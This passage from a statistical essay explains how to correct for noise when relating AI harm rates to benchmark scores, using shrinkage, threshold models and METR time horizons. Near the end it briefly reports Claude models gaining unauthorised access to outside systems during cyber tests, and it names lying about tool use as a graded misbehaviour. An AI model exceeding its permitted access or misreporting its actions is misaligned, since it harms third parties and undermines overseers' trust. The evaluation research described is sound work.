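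Wang's measurements suggest that two models usually share about half of their noise variance. For one question, let V be the variance of each model's result and C the covariance between two models' results. The variance of the difference between the two results is 2V − 2C. Wang found that this is about equal to V on many benchmarks, so C is about V/2. Wang suggests that models share noise because they learn from similar data with similar methods, so the share could be smaller for models built in unusual ways.

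With results for each question, the analyst can estimate the model-specific part directly. For each pair of models, they compute the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' results. They then average this variance over all pairs and divide by twice the number of questions. If only total scores are available, half of X(1 − X)/(n − 1) is a reasonable first guess. In the example, this guess would be 0.006, giving a corrected slope of 18. The split-half method does not need this adjustment.

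Error shared across models because of the judges can also lead to overcorrection. Messing had three AI judges grade 141 responses from four models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8 percent of the error variance in the average rating, and disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7 percent. In safety and ideology tasks, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than Messing's corrected ones. The larger standard errors are appropriate for reporting how safe a model is in absolute terms. But if the same judges grade every model, their overall strictness doesn't affect the slope, and an analyst who subtracted the square of the larger standard error would overcorrect.

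The model-specific noise in the example has two parts. Suppose 0.0014 of the variance comes from tasks that happen to suit a particular model and 0.0056 from luck in a single run. (The standard error of the first part is then half that of the second, a ratio at the upper end of the typical range on MATH500.) Running the test ten times would reduce the run-to-run part to 0.00056 and raise reliability from 0.59 to 0.84, without adding any tasks.

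For an analyst who cares only about these 20 tasks, the 0.0014 is a real difference between models, so the right amount to subtract is 0.0056. If doing well on tasks that happen to suit a model is unrelated to harm, the slope is 0.2/0.0114, or 17.5. Both slopes are correct, 17.5 for benchmark accuracy and 20 for generalized accuracy.

### Short tests and similar models

Large public benchmarks often have hundreds of questions. Tests for dangerous capabilities can be much shorter, since experts may need days to build a realistic task and check that it works. The table uses the hypothetical pass rates from earlier, which average 50 percent, and assumes that all the models take the same tasks once and share half of their noise. The two larger tests are the same sizes as HumanEval (164 programming problems) and SWE-bench Verified (500 software repairs).

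| Number of tasks | Reliability across all models (standard deviation 10 points) | Reliability across frontier models (standard deviation 5 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| 164 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| 500 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

Across a wide range of models, noise in a 500-task benchmark barely flattens the slope relating real-world harm to scores. Among frontier models on a 20-task test, the slope estimated from raw scores is less than a third of its true size. These figures include only random variation in tasks and runs, so an inconsistent judge would flatten the slope further.

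Anand found the same loss of reliability in real data. Differences between systems accounted for 16.6 percent of the variance in grades on the specially selected questions when all systems were included, but 1.9 percent among ten current frontier models. If the other sources of variance stayed the same, reliability with 30 questions and one judge would fall from 0.70 to about 0.18. The share fell from 4.5 to 2.8 percent on MT-Bench and proportionally less on Arena-Hard, from 19.2 to 15.7 percent, so a benchmark can still separate frontier models if its questions are suitable. An analyst should calculate reliability from the models in the regression instead of using a published figure for a wider group.

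### Whether stronger models have noisier scores

Shrinkage with individual weights can give the wrong slope if a model's noise variance is related to its capability. Whether this happens depends partly on the scale of the scores. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) uses item response theory, which fits an S-shaped curve to each question, like the curves behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. A question provides the most information about a model's ability when the model has an even chance of answering it correctly, and very little when it is much too easy or too hard.

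Suppose a test has 20 equally difficult questions. The measured pass rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points for a model that truly passes half of them and 5 points for one that truly passes 95 percent, so the stronger model's pass rate is more precise. But on a logit scale of ability, the standard errors are about 0.45 and 1.03, so the stronger model's noise variance is about five times as large. This happens because a big difference in ability near the top of the test produces only a small difference in pass rate.

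The clearest real example of noisy scores comes from METR's time horizons, which measure ability as the length of task that a model completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR says its intervals often extend a factor of 2 in each direction. The Opus 4.6 interval is about 1.8 times as wide on a logarithmic scale, which implies more than three times the noise variance.

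Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the extra noise to the tests having few very long tasks and to METR having only a rough guess of how long a person would need for many of them. The newsletter Understanding AI adds that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence about the limit of its ability.

Adding hard tasks can make scores less noisy. METR (2026) expanded its tests from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. The upper limit for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR's progress report the next month (METR, 2026) described even the expanded set as nearly saturated.

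In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one new task, models designed AI evaluations and METR's staff scored them, judging none useful. A task that every model fails adds nothing to the spread of scores, and human scorers can disagree.

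However, noise need not rise steadily with ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose almost in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, a small error in a model's estimated ability therefore becomes a large error in its time horizon. We expect horizons in this range, like those at the very top, to be relatively noisy unless the tests have many more tasks that take 2 to 30 minutes.

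An analyst also shouldn't subtract the full noise variance implied by METR's intervals. The intervals allow for luck in the choice of tasks, but the models largely take the same tasks, so they share some of that luck. Errors in the human completion times can be shared too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that including uncertainty about these times widened the intervals by 14 percent. A systematic error in the times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But if it multiplied every horizon by the same factor, the slope of a regression of harm on the logarithm of the horizon wouldn't change.

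In GIM, by contrast, Patel and colleagues found no tendency for run-to-run noise to rise or fall with ability. Their benchmark still had plenty of hard problems, and even the strongest model got a perfect score on only about 39 percent of them. This supports a link between noise and saturation rather than capability as such. It is weaker evidence about total noise, because run-to-run noise is only part of the total. The published standard errors can't show whether total noise varies with ability, because their formula assumes the same residual noise for every model.

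Scores can also differ in precision because evaluators run some models fewer times than others. Patel and colleagues ran Claude 4.7 Opus twice and the other AI models five times, so the run-to-run part of the noise variance is about 2.5 times as large for Claude's score as for the others. An analyst can remove this difference by using only the first two runs of every model, which makes the other models' scores less precise, or can keep all the runs and use the classical correction.

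## Shrinking toward a developer or model-family mean

Models from one developer usually share training data and methods, so they tend to resemble one another. When a model's own score is noisy, the scores of its siblings are useful evidence about it. An analyst can use that evidence by shrinking each score toward its developer's average instead of the average of all models:

shrunken score = wX + (1 − w)m, where w = V / (V + σ²)

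Shrinking toward a developer mean changes two terms in the earlier shrinkage formula. The target m becomes the mean latent property of that developer's models, and V becomes the variance of the latent property among those models. Walters gives a more general version for any set of known characteristics. The analyst regresses the scores on the characteristics, uses the predicted score as the target, and subtracts the average noise variance from the residual variance to get V.

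Suppose developers A and B each have many models, and the latent property averages −1 for A's models and +1 for B's. Its variance is 0.25 within each developer and 1.25 across all the models, and every score has a noise variance of 0.25. Shrinking toward the overall mean gives each score a weight of 1.25/1.5, or 0.83, while shrinking toward the developer means gives it a weight of 0.25/0.5, or 0.5. The average squared error is 0.25 for the raw scores, 0.21 after shrinking toward the overall mean, and 0.125 after shrinking toward the developer means.

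More accurate scores can still give the wrong slope when harm is regressed on them. To get the right slope, the shrinkage and the regression must condition on the same variables. If the regression controls for developer, the shrinkage target must depend on developer too.

### Controlling for the developer

Suppose for now that harm rises by one unit for each unit of the latent property and that the developer has no other effect on harm. An analyst who controls for developer compares models from the same developer. Within a developer, the scores have a variance of 0.5, half of it noise, so the slope on raw scores is 0.5. Shrinking the scores with a weight of 0.5 would correct the slope to 1. Shrinkage toward the overall mean uses a weight of 0.83, because most of the variance it counts as real lies between developers. Controlling for developer removes that variance, so the slope is only 0.5/0.83,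 or 0.6.

| Scores used, with developer as a control | Slope on the score | Harm gap attributed to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Latent property itself | 1 | 0 |
| Raw | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shrunk toward the overall mean | 0.6 | 1 |
| Shrunk toward developer means | 1 | 0 |

The last column shows a second error. B's models cause 2 units more harm than A's on average, entirely because they are more capable. With raw scores, the regression attributes half of this gap to the developer. Shrinking toward the overall mean doesn't help, because multiplying every score by the same factor changes only the coefficient on the score. A regulator who relied on this regression would wrongly conclude that B was careless.

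The size of the error depends on how much of the latent property the controls explain. If they explain a share c of its variance and the scores have reliability λ, shrinking toward the overall mean recovers this fraction of the slope:

(1 − c) / (1 − λc)

In the pass-rate example from earlier sections, suppose differences between developers account for half the variance of the true pass rates. With 20 tasks per model, the slope within developers would be 12.9 instead of 20. With 156 tasks, it would be 17.6.

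### When the developer also affects harm

The opposite mismatch is to shrink toward developer means and then leave developer out of the regression. This causes no problem if a model's developer doesn't affect harm once we know the latent property. But developers also differ in safeguards and number of users. Suppose these differences add δ to the harm rate of each of B's models and subtract δ from that of each of A's.

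The slope across all the models, without controls, then mixes two comparisons. Within a developer, harm rises by β per unit of the latent property. Between the developers, it rises by β + δ. Differences between developers make up 1/1.25, or 80 percent, of the variance of the latent property, so the uncontrolled slope is

β + 0.80δ

Shrinking toward developer means halves the differences between models from the same developer but leaves the gap between the developers unchanged. The shrunken scores have a variance of 1.125, and the gap between developers accounts for 1/1.125, or 89 percent, of it. The slope becomes

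β + 0.89δ

If β is 1 and B's stronger safeguards make δ equal to −1, the slope without controls is 0.20, but the analyst gets 0.11. Noisier scores would move the 0.89 closer to 1, and the analyst would effectively be comparing two developers instead of many models. The classical correction without controls and shrinkage toward the overall mean both give 0.20.

Both 0.20 and the within-developer slope of 1 are correct, but they measure different things. The first describes how harm differs across models on the market, regardless of developer, while the second describes how harm differs between more and less capable models from the same developer. Group-mean shrinkage without the control does not estimate either one.

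### The classical correction with controls

The classical correction can include controls if the analyst adjusts the scores for them first. Chen and colleagues describe the procedure: regress the scores on the controls, keep the residuals, and apply the usual formula to them. With developer as the only control, this means subtracting each developer's average score. In the example, the residual scores have a variance of 0.5 and a covariance with harm of 0.25, so the slope is

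0.25 / (0.5 − 0.25) = 1

The analyst still subtracts the full noise variance, because the adjustment doesn't remove any noise. The same steps work for a numerical control, such as the logarithm of the number of users. Chen and colleagues require that the controls not predict the noise, but when the controls are developer averages, the slope can be correct without this condition. If all of developer B's scores are too high by the same amount, perhaps because B trained on the benchmark, subtracting B's average removes the error from the slope, although the estimated developer effect would still be wrong.

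The divisor matters when families are small. Suppose the 30 models come from 10 developers with three models each. Subtracting 10 estimated averages also removes some of the noise, so the analyst should divide the sums of squares and products by 20 (the number of models minus the number of developers) instead of 30. Dividing by 30 gives an average residual variance of 0.33 and a covariance of 0.167. Subtracting the full noise variance of 0.25 then leaves only 0.083, and the slope comes out at 2, twice its true size. Walters's estimate of the residual variance divides by the number of units. That is fine for large groups, but here shrinking toward group means with this estimate would also double the slope.

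Even with the right divisor, the corrected slope is unstable. With 20 degrees of freedom, the residual variance of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.16, so the denominator of 0.25 has the same standard error. A developer with only one model adds nothing to the estimate, because the model's score equals the developer's average. For the same reason, group-mean shrinkage can't improve that model's score unless the analyst also shrinks the developer's average toward the overall mean.

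### Evidence from psychological tests

Psychologists face the same problem when they ask whether a trait predicts an outcome better than some other variable, such as family income. Bhaktha and Lechner (2021), in *To Score or Not to Score?*, simulated regressions with two predictors, a skill and a covariate that had a correlation of 0.3 with it. They varied the length and quality of the test, the sample size and the strength of the skill's effect, and ran each of the 36 combinations 500 times.

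The table shows the average errors for the least reliable test, which had four items and a reliability of 0.50, when there were 1,000 people and the skill mattered more than the covariate.

| Method | Error in the skill's slope | Error in the covariate's slope |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised average of the items | −35% | +20% |
| Scores shrunk without using the covariate | −6% | +20% |
| Plausible values | −3% | +1% |
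| Joint model of the test and the outcome | Less than 1% | Less than 1% |

The shrunken scores nearly corrected the skill's slope because the covariate explained only 9 percent of the variance in skill. The formula for mismatched controls gives a slope about 5 percent too flat in this case. In the example with two developers, where the control explains 80 percent of the variance, the slope is 40 percent too flat. The covariate's slope was 20 percent too steep with either kind of score, consistent with the result that shrinking toward an overall mean doesn't change the other coefficients.

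The remedy is a covariate-informed score, which psychologists calculate by including the covariate in the prior. Group-mean shrinkage is the simplest example. The problem also arises when the latent property is itself a control, as when an analyst estimates the effect of a safeguard by comparing models that have it with equally capable models that don't. Nguyen and Stuart (2019), in *Propensity score analysis with latent covariates*, warn that the conventional factor score, which uses only the measurement model, often gives biased estimates in such comparisons. They propose a different posterior mean, the inclusive factor score.

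Covariate-informed scores are no longer comparable across groups. *Are Factor Scores Measurement Invariant?* (Lai and Tse, 2024) gives a simulated example in which two groups of 50 people answer the same three test items, but the groups have different means and variances. People with a true value of −0.5 had an expected score of −0.45 in one group and −0.1 in the other. In the example with two developers, a model with a latent property of 0 would have an average shrunken score of −0.5 if A made it and +0.5 if B made it. These scores are suitable for a regression that controls for developer, but a regulator shouldn't use them to hold individual models to a common threshold.

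Lai and Tse also show that such scores can create spurious interactions, meaning that a relationship appears to differ between groups when it doesn't. For example, suppose the shrunken score is the outcome and capability rises equally fast with computing power at every developer. If the shrinkage weights differ between developers, the estimated slopes will differ in proportion to the weights. Using one mean and variance for every group makes the scores comparable again if the items work the same way in each group. But if a regression then controls for developer, its controls won't match those used in the shrinkage. Several common software packages use group-specific means and variances by default, so analysts should check which kind of score they have.

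### Plausible values

Large education surveys often publish several plausible values for each person, typically five or ten, instead of a single score. Each is a random draw from the posterior distribution of the person's ability. The posterior combines the person's answers with a background model, which predicts ability from characteristics such as age and schooling. The analyst runs the regression once for each set of draws and averages the slopes.

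For plausible values, the matching rule also covers the outcome, so the background model must include the outcome as well as the controls. A shrunken score must be computed without the outcome. The table shows results from both methods for the 20-task example, where the true slope is 20, assuming that the latent property explains half the variance in harm.

| Method | Slope if scoring ignores harm | Slope if scoring uses harm |
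|---|---|---|
| Shrunken score (posterior mean) | 20 | 31 |
| Plausible values | 9 | 20 |

Plausible values drawn without the harm data are the random draws discussed earlier, and they leave the slope as flat as raw scores do. Drawing them with the harm data raises their covariance with harm to that of the latent property, which corrects the slope. Computing shrunken scores with the harm data raises their covariance to the same level, but their variance is only 0.0065, compared with 0.010 for the latent property, so the slope is too steep.

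Bhaktha and Lechner put the covariate and the outcomes in their background model, so their plausible values matched the regression. The average error in the skill's slope was mostly below 3 percent and never more than 5.6 percent. Published plausible values rarely match an outside analyst's regression so well. Schofield, Junker and colleagues (2014), in *Predictive Inference Using Latent Variables with Covariates*, prove that including the outcome can introduce a new bias in the analyst's coefficients. Once the publisher has specified how ability depends on the outcome and the controls, Bayes' rule determines how the outcome depends on ability and the controls. The bias can arise if the analyst assumes a different relationship.

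Schofield and colleagues illustrated this with a 1992 survey of American adults, using 4,950 men who worked full time. Each man had answered 8 to 13 questions on reading prose. The survey's background model used about 100 summary variables, which drew on wages, family income, occupation and much else. Schofield and colleagues regressed the logarithm of weekly wages on literacy, race and ethnicity, work experience and location. They compared the published plausible values with their own joint model, which used the men's answers directly and conditioned literacy only on the controls in the wage regression.

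| | Without literacy | Published plausible values | Matched joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black–white gap in log wages | −0.368 | −0.140 | −0.083 |
| Hispanic–white gap in log wages | −0.453 | −0.145 | −0.172 |
| Slope on literacy | | 0.247 | 0.256 |

With the published values, literacy accounted for 62 percent of the Black–white gap, compared with 77 percent in the matched model. The mismatch had the opposite effect on the Hispanic–white gap, so an analyst can't assume that it will exaggerate gaps between groups. The slope on literacy barely changed. Because no one knows the true gaps, the comparison shows only that the choice can affect the results, and the case for the matched model depends on the proof.

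A background model can also make a finding partly circular. *Recurrent and system-specific model-attribution patterns in PISA 2022 science performance* used the plausible values from PISA, an international test of school students, as the outcome, and warns that the fitted associations may partly reconstruct information already in the survey's background model. Similarly, if a capability index used developer to estimate each model's ability, an analyst who then found that developer predicted the index would partly be recovering the index's own assumption. Publishing the result of every task avoids both problems, because outside analysts can then build scores that match their own regressions.

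### Why 30 related models are not 30 independent observations

The formulas from Walters and from Chen and colleagues treat units as independent draws, but AI models in the same family are related. A developer may release several versions of one model in a year, or train a small model on the outputs of a large one. If a developer's filters fail in an unusual way, all its models may cause more harm than their scores predict. These shared prediction errors don't necessarily bias the slope, but they make the usual standard errors too small.

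For an ordinary regression with families of equal size k, a standard approximation is that the true variance of the slope exceeds the usual estimate by a factor of

1 + (k − 1) × r × q

Here r is the correlation between the scores of two models in the same family, and q is the correlation between their residuals, the parts of their harm rates that the line doesn't explain. Suppose six developers have five models each. If family accounts for as much of the variance as in the example with A and B, r is 0.67 for the raw scores. If q is 0.3, the factor is 1.8, so the standard error should be about 34 percent larger, and the 30 models provide about as much information as 17 independent ones.

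Shrinking toward family means makes this worse because it pulls the scores of models in the same family closer together. This shrinkage raises r to 0.89 and the factor to 2.07, so the standard error should be 44 percent larger than the usual formula gives.

Controlling for developer removes any surprise that affects all of a developer's models equally. Closely related models, such as a model and its fine-tuned copy, can still have similar residuals. Bootstrapping whole families, as before, allows for this, but six families give only 462 different combinations, and a few of these can dominate the result. The analyst should therefore use a wider interval, for example by multiplying the standard error by 2.57, the 95 percent value for five degrees of freedom, instead of the 2.05 suited to 30 independent models. Leaving out one developer at a time also shows whether the slope depends on a single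 family.

Models from the same developer can also share noise in their test scores. Suppose 0.10 of the example's noise variance of 0.25 is common to all of a developer's models. Subtracting the developer's average removes that part, so the residual scores have a variance of 0.40 instead of 0.50. The remaining noise variance is 0.15, which is the right amount to subtract. Subtracting 0.25 from 0.40 would instead give a slope of 0.25/0.15, or 1.67, when the true slope is 1. Splitting the tasks in half and subtracting the developer's average from each half's scores gives the right slope without an estimate of the shared noise.

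## Harm that begins above a capability threshold

Some harms don't rise linearly with capability. A model that can complete only half the steps of a cyberattack may cause no more damage than one that can't start, while a model that can complete every step may cause a great deal. Developers' safety frameworks reflect this by calling for stronger safeguards once a model's capability passes a certain level.

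One such level is the Critical cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model meets this threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached this level, and tightened its security controls. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had concluded by September 1, after more tests, that Astra met the threshold.

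This threshold is described in words, with no score attached. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic also describes its thresholds in words, and acknowledges that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed them. An analyst therefore has to choose a cutoff on some evaluation's scale. A company's announcement that a threshold has been met can't always replace that cutoff. For example, Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic declared its threshold for AI-accelerated research met because of what it expected from future models, while judging, with some uncertainty, that its newest model had not met it.

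### Why the usual corrections miss the jump

Suppose the analyst has chosen a cutoff c for the latent property. The simplest model of harm with a threshold is

Y = ρ + τ·1(μ > c) + η

The term 1(μ > c) equals one for models above the cutoff and zero for the rest. The average harm rate is ρ for models below the cutoff and ρ + τ for models above it, so τ is the size of the jump.

Suppose the latent property is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and every score has a noise variance of 1. Reliability is then 0.5. Let c be the 90th percentile of the latent property, about 1.28, so one model in ten is above it.

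The classical correction still recovers the slope of the best-fitting straight line relating harm to the latent property. That slope is 0.18τ per unit. But the line spreads the jump in harm over the whole range of capability. It predicts that harm differs by 0.18τ between a model at 1 and a model at 2, when the real difference is τ.

Many analysts would instead shrink the scores, label every model whose shrunken score exceeds c as dangerous, and compare the two groups. Shrunken scores vary less than the latent property, so only 3.5 percent of models get the label, although the property exceeds c in 10 percent. It exceeds c in 64 percent of the labelled models and 8 percent of the others, so the difference in harm between the groups is 0.64τ − 0.08τ, or 0.56τ.

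| Models labelled dangerous | Share of all models | Truly above c, if labelled | Truly above c, if not | Estimated jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score above c | 18.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% | 0.32τ |
| Highest-scoring tenth | 10% | 47.4% | 5.8% | 0.42τ |
| Shrunken score above c | 3.5% | 64.3% | 8.0% | 0.56τ |
| Latent property above c | 10% | 100% | 0% | τ |

Shrinking does better than using raw scores, because a model then needs a raw score above 2.56 to get the label, and few models reach that by luck alone. Labelling the highest-scoring tenth would give the right number of labels, but more than half of those models are below c. Longer tests help, but even with ten times as many tasks, which would cut the noise variance from 1 to 0.1, the comparison based on shrunken scores would give only 0.80τ.

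An analyst who knew the two error rates could recover τ by dividing 0.56τ by 0.56, but only if harm is constant on each side of the cutoff. If harm also rises with capability within each group, the dangerous models just above c are the least harmful of that group and the most likely not to be labeled dangerous. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* (Keogh and White, 2014) points out that sorting people by a noisy measurement can link misclassification to the outcome in this way, even when the original noise was unrelated to the outcome.

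### Using the probability of being above the threshold

There is a method that does recover τ, if its assumptions hold. Instead of labelling each model, the analyst calculates the probability that it is above c, given its score. With a normal prior and normal noise, this posterior exceedance probability is

p = Φ((S − c) / √v)

Here S is the shrunken score, v is the posterior variance (0.5 in the example) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A model with a raw score of 2 has a shrunken score of 1, which is below the cutoff, but it has a 35 percent probability of being above c. A model with a raw score of 3 has a 62 percent probability. The analyst then regresses harm on p.

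The slope is right for nearly the same reason that shrinkage works for a straight line. The true indicator equals p plus a leftover error, and this error averages zero at every score and noise level. Substituting into the model of harm gives

Y = ρ + τp + τ(1(μ > c) − p) + η

The last two terms are unrelated to p, so the slope on p is τ. The general rule is to average the threshold function over the posterior distribution, because applying the function to the posterior mean gives a different answer. The method also works for yes/no harm. If the probability of a serious incident takes one value below c and another above it, an ordinary regression of incidents on p estimates the difference between the two probabilities.

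Chen and colleagues prove that this regression recovers τ under two conditions. The prior must be correct, including any relation between the latent property and the noise variance, and expected harm must follow the same step at every noise level. Both conditions are much stricter than anything the classical correction needs, and the estimate can be far off if either fails.

If harm rises linearly, by one unit for each unit of the latent property, the models above c cause on average 1.95 units more harm than the rest. The regression on p gives 3.9, twice the true difference, because noise halves the covariance between harm and the predictor but cuts the predictor's variance to a quarter. If harm is a step function instead, noise cuts both to a quarter and the slope is unaffected.

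Suppose that harm does follow a step, but the prior is wrong. Nine-tenths of the models have a latent property of −1/3 and the rest have 3. This distribution has the same mean and variance as the standard normal, and one model in ten is still above c. An analyst who calculated p from a normal prior would estimate a jump of about 1.34τ. The usual empirical Bayes estimates of the mean and variance would not reveal the error, because both would be correct.

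Plotting harm against the scores does not reliably show whether there is a step either. In the original example, noise turns an abrupt jump in harm into a gradual rise. Average harm is 0.13τ above the baseline at a score of 1, 0.35τ at 2, 0.62τ at 3 and 0.85τ at 4. *Methods for Adjusting for Covariate Measurement Error in Flexible Modeling* (Thiébaut, Perperoglou and colleagues, 2026) notes that noise of this kind is likely to make a curved relationship look straighter than it is.

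### Why more models help so slowly

The analyst can estimate the distribution of the latent property from the scores without assuming that it is normal, and with unlimited data could undo the blurring that noise causes. But noise makes the distribution's fine detail hard to recover with finite data, and the size of the jump can depend on that detail.

For instance, suppose a tenth of the models are clustered together, either 0.05 above the cutoff or 0.05 below it. Moving the cluster from below to above shifts its scores by only 0.1, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so the scores look almost the same in both cases. But the move puts a tenth of the models on the dangerous side instead of the safe side, which may greatly change the average difference in harm between the two sides.

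Chen and colleagues prove a theorem about this difficulty. It concerns the worst-case error of the best possible method when the analyst knows how noisy each score is but assumes very little about how harm, the latent property and the noise variance are related. For a straight line, the typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so quadrupling the number of models halves it. For a threshold, the worst-case error does not fall in proportion to any fixed power of the sample size, however small. If it fell in proportion to 1/log n, for example, where n is the number of models, an analyst with 1,000 models would need a million to halve it.

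The theorem covers every function that is not analytic. An analytic function is so smooth that its behaviour over any short stretch determines the rest. A step is not analytic, nor is a hinge, where harm is flat up to c and then rises steadily. The same limit applies when the outcome is whether a model crosses the threshold, as when an analyst asks whether models trained with more computing power are more likely to exceed c. A smooth S-shaped curve is analytic, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but one steep enough to look like a step would probably be almost as hard to estimate from a realistic number of models.

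This is a worst-case result, so a particular set of models may be easier to analyse. The theorem also no longer applies if an analyst assumes a normal prior and harm that jumps at the cutoff, but the precision then comes from those assumptions. Reducing the noise is more dependable. The theorem covers the case where the number of models grows while their scores stay noisy, and testing the models near the cutoff for longer shows more directly which side they are on.

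### From 10,058 neighbourhoods to 30 models

Chen and colleagues also simulated the problem, using the noise levels of the 10,058 neighbourhoods from their earlier simulations. They drew each neighbourhood's true mobility from a normal distribution and placed the threshold at either the 75th or the 90th percentile. The jump was large enough to account for half the variance in the outcome. They repeated each simulation 500 times with three methods:

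- Regression on exceedance probabilities calculated from the true prior gave estimates centred on the true jump. They were more precise at the 75th percentile, where the two groups are closer in size.
- Regression on exceedance probabilities from a flexible prior, estimated from the scores, also gave estimates centred on the truth, but they were much more widely scattered.
- Comparing neighbourhoods with shrunken estimates above and below the threshold gave a substantially biased answer, even though the shrinkage used the true prior.

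The second result is the most discouraging for AI, because the flexible method was imprecise even with more than 10,000 units. Thiébaut and colleagues designed a comparison of methods for recovering curved relationships from noisy data. Two of their five curves were flat up to a threshold and then rose. They used similarly large datasets in the first stage, with 15,000 people each, partly so that the flexible methods would converge.

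An analyst with 30 AI models practically has to assume a prior. In the worked example, about three of the 30 would truly be above c, and there is a 4 percent chance that none would be. There is a 34 percent chance that no model would have a shrunken score above c, which would make the simple comparison impossible. If the jump again accounts for half the variance in harm, regression on exceedance probabilities has a standard error of about 0.6τ by the usual large-sample formula, even with the correct prior. The standard error would be 0.18τ if the latent property could be observed directly. Reducing it to 0.2τ with scores this noisy would take about 290 models.

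With a few dozen models, an estimated jump mostly reflects the assumed prior and the assumed step. The exceedance probabilities are still useful, because a regulator can act on a 35 percent chance that a model is above a dangerous level without knowing τ. OpenAI did something similar in August, when it tightened its controls before concluding that Astra met the threshold. An analyst who reports a jump should also report the corrected straight-line slope and show how much the jump changes under other plausible priors and cutoffs.

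### Incident counts and yes/no harm

Smooth curves are much easier to handle. Incident counts often suit a Poisson regression, in which each extra unit of the latent property multiplies the expected count by the same factor, e^β. Logistic regression is the usual choice for yes/no harm, such as whether a model contributed to any serious incident. There, each extra unit multiplies the odds by e^β.

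Biostatisticians correct for measurement error with regression calibration, which replaces the latent property with its expected value given the score and any controls. This expected value is a shrunken score. Keogh and White note that the method is exact when the relationship is a straight line but often only approximate when it is a curve.

It works well for counts. If the latent property is normally distributed given the score, with posterior variance v, then

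log(expected count) = α + βS + β²v/2

With equal noise, the last term is the same for every model, so the slope on S is β and only the intercept is wrong. *Measurement error and precision medicine* (2019) describes the same pattern for this class of models. In the worked example with β = 1, the intercept is 0.25 too high, so the fitted curve would overstate a new, precisely measured model's expected incidents by 28 percent. When noise differs between models, the last term differs too, and leaving it out can bias the slope. If half the models had noise-free scores and half had a noise variance of 1, the slope would be about 4 percent too flat even under precision independence. Adding v to the regression as a second predictor removes this bias.

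In logistic regression, the slope itself is too flat. A refinement that Keogh and White describe implies that the slope on shrunken scores is approximately

β / √(1 + 0.35β²v)

When v is 0.5, the slope is about 2 percent too flat if β is 0.5 and 23 percent too flat if β is 2. A β of 2 is a very strong relationship, since a one-standard-deviation increase in capability multiplies the odds of harm by more than seven.

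*Bayesian correction for covariate measurement error* (2016) reports the same pattern in simulations where about 20 percent of people had the outcome. At a reliability of 0.5, regression calibration was unbiased for a moderate effect (β = 0.5) but underestimated the slope for a strong one (β = 2). Some of that bias remained even at a reliability of 0.9. A full Bayesian model, which estimates the latent property and the outcome together, had only a slight bias for the strong effect. For the moderate effect, it was less accurate than regression calibration, with some upward bias and more variable estimates.

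The approximation is also good when harm is rare and the latent property is normally distributed, a condition given in *Testing gene–environment interactions in the presence of confounders and mismeasured environmental exposures*. The odds of a rare event almost equal its probability, so the logistic curve behaves like the curve for counts. Serious incidents may be rare for most models, but the condition can fail for the most capable models if their risk is high.

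## Measuring real-world harm and relating scores to it

A regression of harm on scores needs a harm rate for each model, which is usually harder to get than the score. Developers can grade samples of real conversations, but outsiders rarely see those conversations. Incident databases and misuse reports are easier to access, but they contain only cases that someone noticed and reported. A popular model can also have more entries than a more dangerous one, and these sources usually lack the usage data needed to correct for that.

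Even a developer with full records may find too few serious incidents to compare models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases among about 141,000 transcripts. It later found a fourth that this search had missed, then scanned about 481 million internal transcripts and found no others as serious. Three cases in 141,000 is about 2 per 100,000, while four in 481 million is less than 1 per 100 million. Neither rate describes customers' use, and with only four cases, the expected number could be from about 1 to 10.

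Researchers can use results from controlled trials in place of incident data. In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to do a task with or without an AI model, and the difference in results measures how much the model helped. A persuasion trial measures changes in opinion in the same way. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but each trial covers only one or a few models, so estimating a slope across models would require many trials of the same task.

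Other exercises rely on judgment instead of a comparison group. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from a biology exercise that Anthropic ran with teams of experts. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Claude Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so a large time saving did not mean the plans would work.

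### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Williams and colleagues used production traffic to forecast harm rates directly. They took real ChatGPT conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of tools. The forecast for each kind was the share of replies that showed it. After release, GPT-5 Thinking labelled real conversations with the new model in the same way.

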